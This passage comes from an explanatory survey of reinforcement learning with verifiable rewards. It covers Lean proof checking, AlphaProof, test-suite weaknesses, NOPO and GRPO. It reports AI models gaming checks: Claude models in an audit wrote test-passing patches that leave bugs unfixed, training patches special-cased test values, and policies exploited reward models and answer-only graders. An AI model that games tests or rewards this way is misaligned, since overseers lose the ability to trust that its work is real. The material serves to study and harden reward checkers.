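3. It compares the two statements, together with every definition they depend on.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms that the user allowed.
5. It replays the proof through the kernel.

Comparing definitions enforces the rule that a producer must not be able to change the instance. If a solution redefines "prime" so that every number is prime, its theorem no longer matches the challenge. The user must not compile the solution before running Comparator, since hostile code in the solution could rewrite the challenge file to match it.

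Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file is right. The manual lists its correctness among the remaining assumptions, along with the soundness of Lean's logic, the security of the sandbox and the absence of a bug common to all the checkers in use. So a person has to read the statement and, where there is doubt, each definition behind it. For the Riemann hypothesis this took little work, because the statement is one line long and depends on definitions that many people had already used. The Yang–Mills case is harder because a statement about quantum fields depends on definitions that few people can judge, and automatic checking cannot replace their judgment.

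People can test a definition by seeing what follows from it. Loeffler and Stoll used theirs to prove Dirichlet's theorem, the classical result that certain sequences of evenly spaced numbers contain infinitely many primes. A badly wrong definition of these functions would probably have made that impossible. Sutherland similarly tried using the new theorem to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Such tests can expose a mistake in a definition, and passing them makes a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

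Neither Comparator nor a second kernel would have caught the Navier–Stokes mismatch, because both compare Lean code only with other Lean code. Somebody has to compare the paper with the code to find it.

### Training a prover on the kernel's verdicts

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from the results of Lean's proof checks. In 2024, it helped reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Lean's timeline, the full paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025.

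AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is the list of goals left to prove, and a move is a tactic. For the small theorem above, one move assumes that p and q hold, which leaves the goal "q and p". Another splits that goal into q and p, and two more moves prove them. Lean carries out each move and returns the new position, or reports that the move is illegal. AlphaProof wins when no goals remain. Each tactic takes a point off the score, so training favors shorter proofs.

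A neural network suggests promising tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program uses both to explore a tree of possible continuations, as AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system, did for chess and Go. The network first learned to imitate the steps of human proofs in Mathlib. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the system tried to prove many statements, and the network trained on the proofs it found. As the network improved, the search could find harder proofs, which became new training examples.

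The method needs far more problems than people have formalized. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, which yielded some 80 million statements. Many of the translations were wrong. Such errors would distort a benchmark score, but they do less harm in training, because a proof of a mistranslated problem is still a correct proof of the statement as written, and the network can learn from it. Vacuous statements are the exception, since they mainly teach a model to look for contradictory assumptions.

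AlphaProof also tried to disprove statements. If a mistranslation is false, its negation may have a proof, which the kernel can also certify. This avoids a limitation of planted problems, where a model is never rewarded for recognizing that no solution exists. A statement gives no signal only if the system can neither prove nor disprove it within its budget. The budget corresponds to Gödel's n, and raising it makes more statements useful but increases the compute needed for each attempt.

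For each of the hardest problems, DeepMind added a second round of training after the problem was known. AlphaProof generated many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and trained on them until it could prove the original. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the contest. A separate system solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, whereas the students had nine hours for all six. People had also translated the problems into Lean, so the result measured how well the system could prove statements that were already correctly formalized.

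By 2026, Lean's developers were running a public leaderboard for proving difficult theorems. Each task is a fixed statement with "sorry" where the proof should be. In September 2026, Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, was in first place with 264 problems solved. Entrants submit their own solutions, so the count shows that accepted proofs exist but not how much computation or human help went into them.

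Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis also used Lean differently from AlphaProof. AlphaProof used Lean at every move, and its search could consider only what a tactic could express. In the announcement that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes a search conducted largely through mathematical ideas. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and Claude proposed decisive steps for extending the combination to the whole numbers. The two then formalized the argument. A model that reasons in ordinary mathematical language can pursue an idea long before anyone knows how to write it in Lean, but Lean's kernel cannot catch errors until the formal version exists.

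## Programs checked by test suites

Programmers usually check code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones; they rarely prove it correct. RLVR for programming mostly uses the same method. A set of such tests, called a test suite, takes little compute to run and doesn't require a complete formal statement of the program's task. But a suite can rarely show that a program is correct, even though it can reveal errors.

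### One failing test outweighs five passing ones

This Python function should sort a list of numbers. It repeatedly finds the smallest number left, adds it to the result and removes it from the list:

```
def sort(items):
    result = []
    while items:
        smallest = min(items)
        result.append(smallest)
        items = [x for x in items if x != smallest]
    return result
```

Suppose the test suite consists of the lists [], [7], [2, 1], [3, 1, 2] and [5, −1, 4, 0]. The function sorts all five correctly. But it sorts [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2], because the line that removes the smallest number removes every copy of it.

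The list 2, 1, 2 is a short proof that the function is wrong. Anyone can run the function on it and see that a number has disappeared, without reading the code. The other five tests prove only that the function handles five lists correctly, but "this function sorts" is a claim about infinitely many lists. If we limit the size of the inputs and the running time, and a program can quickly check each output, then "this program has a bug" is a claim in NP, with the failing input as its certificate. "This program has no bug" is in co-NP, like the claim that a formula is unsatisfiable.

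Testing every input is seldom possible. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second. Random tests give statistical evidence instead. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has only a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 random tests. But this estimate holds only for inputs from the same source as the tests. If a tester fills lists of ten with random 32-bit integers, a repeated number turns up about once in 95 million lists, so the tests would almost certainly miss the sorting bug. Tests on lists of ten people's ages would find it quickly.

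### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

No tool can determine from the code of every program whether that program is correct for all inputs. The basic obstacle is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this problem in every case.

Suppose someone had written such a program, called halts. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program p and uses halts to find out whether p stops when its input is its own code. If halts returns "yes", D loops forever, and if halts returns "no", D stops. When D runs on its own code, it stops exactly when halts predicts that it won't, so halts is wrong about D.

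In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every nontrivial property of what programs compute. Such a property depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, and it is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. Correct sorting is one example. For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then sorts its own list by a reliable method. Q sorts correctly if P stops on x, but never returns anything if P runs forever. A tool that could always determine whether a program sorts correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

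Rice's theorem rules out a single tool that gives a correct answer for every program. A tool can still answer "don't know" in hard cases, or accept only programs written in a restricted language where every program halts. Programmers usually know why their program works, so they can also supply a proof with it, as in proof-carrying code. The checker then only has to check the steps of the proof.

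In any sound proof system, some correct programs have no proof of correctness. Suppose we change Q so that, given a list of n numbers, it runs P on x for at most n steps. If P has stopped by then, Q returns a wrong answer, and otherwise it sorts the list. This version is correct exactly when P never stops on x. If every correct program of this kind had a proof in the system, we could solve the halting problem by running P while searching for a proof that Q is correct, since one of the two would eventually succeed. No program can solve the halting problem, so for some choices of P and x, Q sorts correctly but has no proof in that system. A programmer who needs to sort a list can avoid this problem by deleting the part that runs P, which leaves an ordinary sorting program.

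### How much test suites miss

HumanEval, the programming test from the *Tülu 3* comparison, originally had only a few tests per exercise. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded its tests 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes, by up to 19 to 29 percent, depending on k. Eleven percent of the benchmark's own reference solutions also contained errors. For MBPP, a similar benchmark, the original tests accept 15.3 percent of the programs that an extended suite rejects. Inspection found only about half of these accepted programs to be wrong, so a larger suite can also reject correct programs.

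Tests for changes to large software projects have similar weaknesses. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task combines a bug report from an open-source Python project with the project's tests and the fix that its developers adopted. Rajan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, try to write patches (changes to the code) that passed the tests without fixing the bug. A passing patch counted only if it behaved differently from the adopted fix on at least one new input. The model succeeded on 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4 percent. The more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8 percent, averaged over three runs.

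The comparison with the adopted fix was necessary because, on three further tasks, Sonnet 4's only passing "wrong" patches were in fact the correct fix. Gupta and Joshi's survey quotes a rate of 28.5 percent from an earlier version of the audit, which the lower figure has replaced.

Even the corrected rates may overstate the problem. The attacking model saw part of the adopted fix, which a model in training would not see. Without that part, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0 percent. A patch can also differ from the adopted fix and still be acceptable, because a bug report often leaves some behavior unspecified. If we count only differences on inputs that the report describes, the rates are 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5. All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

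Models write fewer wrong patches when they aren't asked to write them. Rajan also examined 873 patches from the training data of a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. All had passed their tests, and none matched the original fix word for word. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the original fix, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong. Some of these patches treated the specific values in the tests as special cases. Among 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong. These counts rely on AI reviewers, and the DeepSWE figure is a lower bound, but they suggest that models in ordinary use exploit far fewer weaknesses than an attacker can find.

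A language model can write more tests, but they may reject correct fixes. Rajan ran 111 such tests on the adopted fixes, which a valid test should accept. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) rejected the fix. Another language model's judgments of whether a new test blocked a particular wrong patch were also unreliable. Of its 61 "yes" answers that could be checked by running the code, 30 were wrong. Later work did better by running every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong patch. For 290 of 324 wrong patches, it produced tests that accept the fix and reject the wrong patch. Each of these tests closes one known gap, but a different wrong patch may still pass.

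Failures can also mislead, because a failing test proves a program wrong only if the test itself is right. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. The correct result for the list 2, 1, 2 is clear, but a test for a large project may require an error message to use specific wording that isn't in the bug report.

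Trainers can look for such faults before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested reward checkers by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Ray built deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic answers, structured commands and short programs, and compared them with stricter versions. The faulty checkers accepted 83 percent of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87 percent of the wrong commands and 56 percent of the wrong programs, while the stricter ones accepted none. Because Ray inserted the faults, these rates don't indicate how common such faults are in practice. The experiment is more informative about which repairs help. In one series of tests on code, requiring a function to return the right value cut the false-positive rate from 55 to 26 percent, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero on the same programs.

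Ray also tried an existing open-source checker for mathematics, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All ten mentioned the correct number without giving it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is a bug depends on what the trainer wanted. A stricter checker rejected them but also accepted fewer answer formats.

### Learning only from failures

If failures are reliable evidence and passes are not, a trainer can learn from the failures alone. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* introduced NOPO, one such method, in November 2026. In the paper, a check is one-sided when nearly every output it rejects is wrong but a substantial share of those it accepts are too.

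A test suite can reject most wrong programs and still pass more wrong programs than correct ones. On the TACO benchmark, the public tests that come with each problem rejected 87.9 percent of the wrong programs written by a small model, Qwen3-4B, and no correct ones. Yet 64.5 percent of the programs that passed were wrong, because so few were correct to begin with. These figures imply that about 94 of every 100 programs were wrong, and that about 11 of those passed along with the 6 correct ones.

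Standard RLVR would make all 17 passing programs more probable. NOPO uses only the other 83 and makes them less probable. For each rejected output, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

(2/β) log(1 + ρ^β)

where β is a positive constant. Lowering ρ reduces the loss, but with diminishing effect. The strength of the push on the output's log-probability is 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β). This equals 1 when the two models give the output the same probability. If β is 1 and the policy has already cut the probability to a tenth, the push is down to 0.18. This keeps training from suppressing the same failures without limit.

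Making some outputs less probable necessarily makes others more probable, and the loss doesn't determine which. If every attempt at a problem fails, the new favorites may be just as bad. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the share of attempts that passed. With G attempts per problem, of which c passed, the contribution of one problem is

(c/G) × (1/G) × (the sum of the losses of the rejected outputs)

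Passing outputs enter this formula only as a count, so training never directly reinforces any of them. The model learns nothing from a problem if none of its 16 attempts pass, because the weight is zero, or if all 16 pass, because there are no rejected outputs to suppress. When the rejected outputs have equal losses, the contribution is proportional to (c/G)(1 − c/G), which is largest when half of the attempts pass.

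The experiments covered three programming benchmarks with public tests, logic puzzles with checks on format and permitted values, and olympiad mathematics, where the model looked for errors in its own solutions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B in percent. GRPO is the standard algorithm that DeepSeek used. The last three columns give the probability that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

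| Benchmark | Wrong outputs that the check rejects | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Before training | After GRPO | After NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | 87.9 | 64.5 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | 91.3 | 20.7 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 89.2 | 24.0 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic) | 34.8 | 73.0 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 12.5 | 46.3 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

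With the larger Qwen3-8B, NOPO also did best on four of the five benchmarks. GRPO did better on mathematics, where the check caught only 9 percent of wrong solutions and so gave NOPO little to learn from.

The advantage depends on having many attempts. On CodeContests, Qwen3-4B solved 25.0 percent of problems on the first attempt before training, 26.9 percent after NOPO and 37.2 percent after GRPO. With 512 attempts, the rates were 51.1, 67.0 and 48.5 percent, respectively. NOPO preserved a wider variety of approaches than GRPO, and some of them solved problems that the original model never solved. But a user who gets 512 programs still has to find a correct one, and the public tests can't reliably identify it. GRPO was clearly better for someone who will run the first program the model writes, even though it had learned from false positives.

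NOPO also requires rejections to be reliable. The paper assumes this of public tests because every correct program must pass them. That assumption is reasonable for programming contests with exact input and output rules, but the SWE-bench audits suggest it would be risky for bug fixes in large projects.

### Programs that come with a proof

Code has a true certificate when it comes with a proof of correctness instead of test results on a sample of inputs. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task precisely. A specification has a precondition, which limits the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which relates each output to its input. The model must deliver a program and a certificate that together let a checker establish that, for every permitted input, the program stops and its output meets the postcondition. For sorting, the postcondition is that the output is in order and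 contains each number exactly as often as the input does. The faulty function above has no such proof because it violates the second of these requirements.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs by describing what stays true while a program runs. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. It moves the last digit of the original number to the end of the result until no digits are left. Starting from 123, the pair of remaining digits and result goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. In this example, the invariant is that continuing from the current pair leads to the right answer. This is true at the start, each pass preserves it, and when no digits remain, the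 result must be the answer, however many digits the original number had.

How someone writes a program affects how hard it is to prove correct. Li and colleagues compare two programs that find the largest number in a list. One compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and its proof follows the same steps, from shorter lists to longer ones. The other is shorter and goes through the list keeping a running maximum, but its proof first needs a more general statement about a running maximum that starts from an arbitrary value. Li and colleagues therefore had models plan the program and the proof together. This method solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two simpler methods.

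### The zlib theorem

The best-known example of AI-written code with a proof is a Lean version of zlib, a C library that many programs use to compress data. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura, Lean's chief developer, describes how Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude translate the library with little human guidance. Claude had no special training for proofs. The Lean version passed the original library's tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the project took about 660 sessions with Claude between February and April 2026.

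The main theorem is that compressing any sequence of bytes shorter than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. No test suite could establish this, since there are more than 10^240 possible inputs of just 100 bytes. The size limit came from a cap on the number of steps that Claude used to complete the proof. By June, a maximum size that the user can choose had replaced this limit, according to slides from Lean's developers.

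The theorem proves only that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. It would hold even if both functions returned their input unchanged and nothing got smaller. On its own, it also doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed files, that the code is fast, or that it handles damaged files safely. The evidence that the Lean version behaves like the C library comes from the tests it passed. The proof doesn't rule out bugs in the C library, which is the version most software runs.

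*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from spring 2026, describes a test of these limits. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation and had Claude attack the remaining code without telling it that the code had proofs. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it that could still affect users. A malformed archive could crash the program through a part of the library that had no proofs, and there was a memory error in the runtime system that every compiled Lean program depends on.

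Companies can combine proofs and tests to cover code that isn't written in Lean. Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, has a Lean model with proofs and a separate production version in Rust. De Moura's May 2026 slides report that about 100 million random tests compare the two every night, and Amazon releases no new version until the proofs and tests are up to date. Only tests link the proven model to the code that customers run, so a rare difference between the two could still go unnoticed.

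### Current success rates

VeriContest, a May 2026 benchmark of competitive-programming problems in Rust, tests the stages of producing verified code separately. When the benchmark was released, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote a correct program from the description on 92.2 percent of problems in a single attempt and a correct specification on 48.3 percent. Given both the program and the specification, it wrote an acceptable proof on 14.0 percent. It completed all three stages from the description alone on 5.3 percent.

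Five months later, proving was no longer the obstacle. Serbanuta and colleagues translated all 1,007 programs and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Opus 5.5 could revise its proof after each failed check, while GPT-5.5 had only one attempt, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But no proof needed more than seven official checks, and 71 percent passed the first. Using the benchmark's original verification tool, Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, although those proofs were public and the model may have seen them.

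Other kinds of code were harder. In August, Li and colleagues gave models only a specification and asked for both the program and the proof. Their best results were 77.2 percent on Verina (mostly textbook tasks), 48.1 percent on AlgoVeri (classical algorithms), and 22.2 percent on tasks from 108 real software libraries, where several functions had to work together. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) later settled all 189 Verina tasks by proving or disproving a fixed statement for each. The researchers then generated harder statements about translated Rust programs, and their system proved 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000 within 30 minutes each. The generator was meant to produce some false statements, so this figure may understate how many the system could settle.

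### Who writes the specification?

In all the October results, the model received the statement to prove. Writing that statement is now the harder part. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested this on real bug reports. An AI agent given a correct formal specification fixed between 94.0 and 96.2 percent of the bugs, depending on the verification tool, up from 85.0 percent. The agent showed no real improvement when it wrote its own specification and proved its code against it. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that poor specifications remained a bottleneck for producing verified code from a description.

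The reason is that a misunderstanding can enter both the specification and the code. If a model's specification for sorting leaves out the condition on the elements, Lean would accept a proof that the faulty function above meets it. Specifications also omit things that their writers take for granted. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes met the specifications in Verina and AlgoVeri with exponential-time programs, because the specifications didn't limit running time. They had to add a plain-language instruction about the expected speed.

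People can test a specification much like a program. Serbanuta and colleagues ran their translated specifications on known correct results, which the specifications should accept, and on altered ones, which they should reject. This worked for 658 of the 1,007, and AI agents reviewed the others, some only by sampling. *claimcheck* (2026) checks for errors in meaning. One language model translates the formal specification into plain English without seeing the original request, and a separate step compares the translation with the request. A model that had seen the request might translate a specification that requires only increasing order as "sort the list". These checks are also falsifiers, since nobody can prove that a specification matches an intention that exists only in ordinary language.

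A simple program can sometimes serve as the specification. In a talk in March 2026, de Moura showed a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree-shaped data structure. An AI model wrote a more elaborate version designed for efficiency and proved that it always gives the same result, in about 70 lines altogether. The user only has to understand the three lines. This works well when a slow, obviously correct program is easy to write, as it is for sorting. For a medical device or a voting system, de Moura notes, deciding what counts as correct also involves values. He adds that a formal specification makes those choices public but doesn't settle who should make them.

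## How a checker's verdicts train a model

A checker returns a verdict on one output at a time, and training uses millions of these verdicts to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Most openly released reasoning models are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, or a close variant.

### One update, step by step

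Take the five-point network from the section on constraint problems, and suppose that a complete Hamiltonian path earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. One GRPO update on this instance works as follows:

1. The current policy writes a group of outputs, say eight.
2. The checker tests each one. Suppose two are complete paths and six are not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, 2/8 = 0.25, from each reward. This leaves 0.75 for the outputs that passed and −0.25 for those that failed.
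4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, which for rewards of 0 and 1 with mean p is √(p(1 − p)). Here that is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The quotient is the output's advantage, about +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure.
5. It changes the weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable, with a force proportional to the advantage.

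The eight advantages add up to zero, so an output gets a positive advantage only by scoring higher than others in its group. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more influence. If only one of the eight outputs passes, its advantage is +2.65. If six pass, each gets +0.58, and each of the two failures gets −1.73. On hard instances, GRPO therefore mostly reinforces the few successes, and on easy ones it mostly suppresses the few failures. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the instance has no effect.

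A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The update weights every token in an output by the same advantage. In the two outputs that passed, it reinforces any false starts along with the steps that led to the path, because the checker's verdict doesn't distinguish between them.

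GRPO also limits how far the policy can move. Let ρ be an output's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be its advantage. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1*, which training tries to maximize, is the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. If ε is 0.2, once a passing output has become 20 percent more probable, making it even more probable in this update does not increase the objective. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

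Researchers have since changed several of these details. Gupta and Joshi mention Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which discards groups whose outputs all have the same reward.

### Why the success rate rises

Mroueh (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that an idealized form of GRPO raises the probability of success above the starting model's. In this version, each round finds the policy that exactly maximizes the objective. Each output's probability under that policy is its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(A/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

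All accepted outputs have the same advantage, so they all get the same factor, and all rejected outputs share a smaller one. If p is the success rate after the previous round, the new odds of success are the starting model's odds multiplied by

exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p))))

This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The multiplier is always greater than 1, so the success rate after every round is higher than the starting model's. For example, if the starting rate is 0.25 and β is 1, the starting odds are 1 to 3 and the multiplier is about 10. The new odds are 10 to 3, a success rate of 0.77. Further rounds bring it to about 0.81, where it settles.

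The proof assumes that the reward is 0 or 1, that there is no clipping, and that the KL penalty is always measured against the starting model. It also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over outputs and that the starting success rate is neither 0 nor 1. DeepSeek's training used clipping and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so it did not meet all of these assumptions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that each round improves on the previous one, and with some settings the success rate keeps oscillating. It also covers only the instance used in training, not new problems.

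Mroueh tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. With the β of 0.1 used in this experiment, the formula predicts a success rate of nearly 100 percent on any question the model could sometimes solve before training. The success rate therefore rose, as the theory predicts, but by less than predicted. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. The test questions were also different from the training questions.

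"Success" in this theorem means only that the checker accepts the output. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. If the checker is sound, a higher acceptance rate also means that more outputs are correct, at least for the relation it tests.

### Checkers and learned reward models

The theorem would hold for any reward of 0 or 1, so it doesn't explain why trainers prefer a checker to a reward model learned from human preferences. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual method. People compare pairs of the language model's replies, and the reward model learns to give each reply a score R, on the assumption that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

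1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

When one reply scores a point higher than another, people choose it about 73 percent of the time. Finally, training adjusts the policy to maximize the score.

A reward model has to estimate the score of a solution unlike any in its training data. A checker for Hamiltonian paths defines the reward for every possible output, including paths nobody has seen, and a programmer can write it without solving any instance of the problem. This suggests that trainers who generate their own problems should generate checkers rather than answers.

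He, Weir and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *RESYN*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 write 418 environments, each with a problem generator and a checker, and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For comparison, they trained the same model on reference answers that Claude either computed by writing and running code or worked out in words. The table shows the scores, in percent, on two collections of reasoning tasks, BIG-Bench Hard and its more difficult successor.

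| Source of the reward | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.9 | 11.2 |
| Checker written in code | 75.2 | 14.6 |
| Reference answer computed by code | 74.9 | 14.2 |
| Reference answer worked out in words | 68.8 | 14.3 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the large difference was between code and words, and whether the code checked a solution or computed the answer made almost no difference. On the harder collection, all three methods did about equally well. The "checker" group wasn't limited to certificates. In the paper's example, the task is to find the cost of the cheapest route across a grid, and the program checks the model's number by computing the lowest cost itself. The RLVE experiments had left open whether certificates add anything to answer keys that a program computes on demand. These results suggest certificates add little when a program can solve the task.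 Certificates should matter more for tasks that no available program can solve, but He and colleagues didn't test those separately.

A certificate checker also gives full credit to any valid solution, not just the one the generator planted. A reward model might score two equally valid solutions differently because human raters preferred the style of one, and training would then push the policy toward that style.

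Learned scores can also become less accurate as training succeeds. The reward model was trained only on replies from the policy's starting version, and the policy's replies gradually stop resembling them. Ackermann and colleagues show that collecting more comparisons of the old replies doesn't solve this. A reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, and the best fit for the old replies is generally not the best fit for the new ones.

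They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. If the current policy is twice as likely as the original to write each of the two replies in a pair, that pair counts four times as much. Retraining after every policy update would be ideal, but it would take too much computation, so they do it only at intervals. The method improved results in summarization and chatbot tasks. A program that checks paths needs no such correction, because it applies the same rule to every output, however much the policy has changed.

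The time and compute needed to check each output matter because training produces so many. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and 16 outputs per question, or about 5.3 million outputs. At one minute each, a person would need more than 40 years of full-time work to check them. A reward model avoids that labor, but it is a large neural network that has to process every output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that a checking program needs no second model, uses almost no compute per sample and always gives the same output the same score. However, running a large test suite or checking a long formal proof can take considerable time.

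The most important difference appears when training optimizes the reward very strongly. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained a smaller model to imitate its preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training against the smaller model can eventually lower the score from the large one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies, which a policy can exploit without improving its answers.

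DeepSeek had the same problem with its reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. The company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final training stage.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still give high scores to some bad outputs, and strong optimization in effect searches for them. A sound checker never accepts an output that violates its specification, but training can still exploit a gap between the specification and what was intended. Mroueh notes that the Tülu 3 team observed reward hacking when the KL penalty was weak, even with output constraints that a program can test exactly.

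### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

In mathematics, the most common specification gap is between a correct final answer and a correct solution. One problem from the 2024 AIME competition concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the largest number that is less than the square of the diagonal BD in every such rhombus. The answer is 480.

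The language model Qwen2.5-32B gave this answer after two mistakes. It assumed that the rhombus had to be a square, and it required the point (a/2, a/2) to lie on the hyperbola, where a is the length of BD. The corners of a square with diagonal a are closer to the center than that point, so the model got a squared diagonal of 480 instead of 960, the value for the only square that fits. A checker that compares answers with a key would give this solution full reward.

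*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists other ways a wrong solution can reach the right answer. A problem may ask for m + n when the correct values are 7 and 22, and a model that finds 9 and 20 still answers 29. In a "miracle step", the model gets x = −827 from a wrong equation and simply writes the correct x = 73 in the next line.

Such errors are common enough to affect training. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports that 6.6 percent of 996 correct answers came with very poor reasoning. In an analysis of 1,000 solutions by a Qwen3-8B model, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 18.2 percent of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong. About half of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right, and a reward based only on the answer would make those steps less likely.

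*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on final answers nevertheless improves reasoning. The main assumption in its proof is that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does. With large enough groups of sampled responses, the average advantage is then positive for sound reasoning and negative for unsound reasoning.

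Suppose that 10 percent of a model's outputs contain sound reasoning and 90 percent of those reach the correct answer, while 10 percent of the unsound outputs reach it by luck. Then 18 percent of all outputs pass, half of them by luck. Each lucky output has an advantage of +2.13, the same as a sound output that passes. But most unsound outputs fail, so their average advantage is −0.21, compared with +1.87 for sound outputs.

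In Mroueh's idealized version of GRPO, all accepted outputs gain by the same factor, so training on this one question could raise the share of sound reasoning from 10 percent to at most 50 percent. By then every output passes, so the advantages are zero. Any further improvement has to come from other questions, where a sound method is more likely to work again than a lucky shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. Training reinforces a model's mistaken belief if that belief happens to produce correct answers.

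Wen and colleagues' experiments address a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. Earlier studies had found that a model without RLVR catches up with its RLVR-trained version if both get enough attempts per problem, which suggested that RLVR only increases how often a model produces solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the successes without RLVR were guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64 percent of the time.

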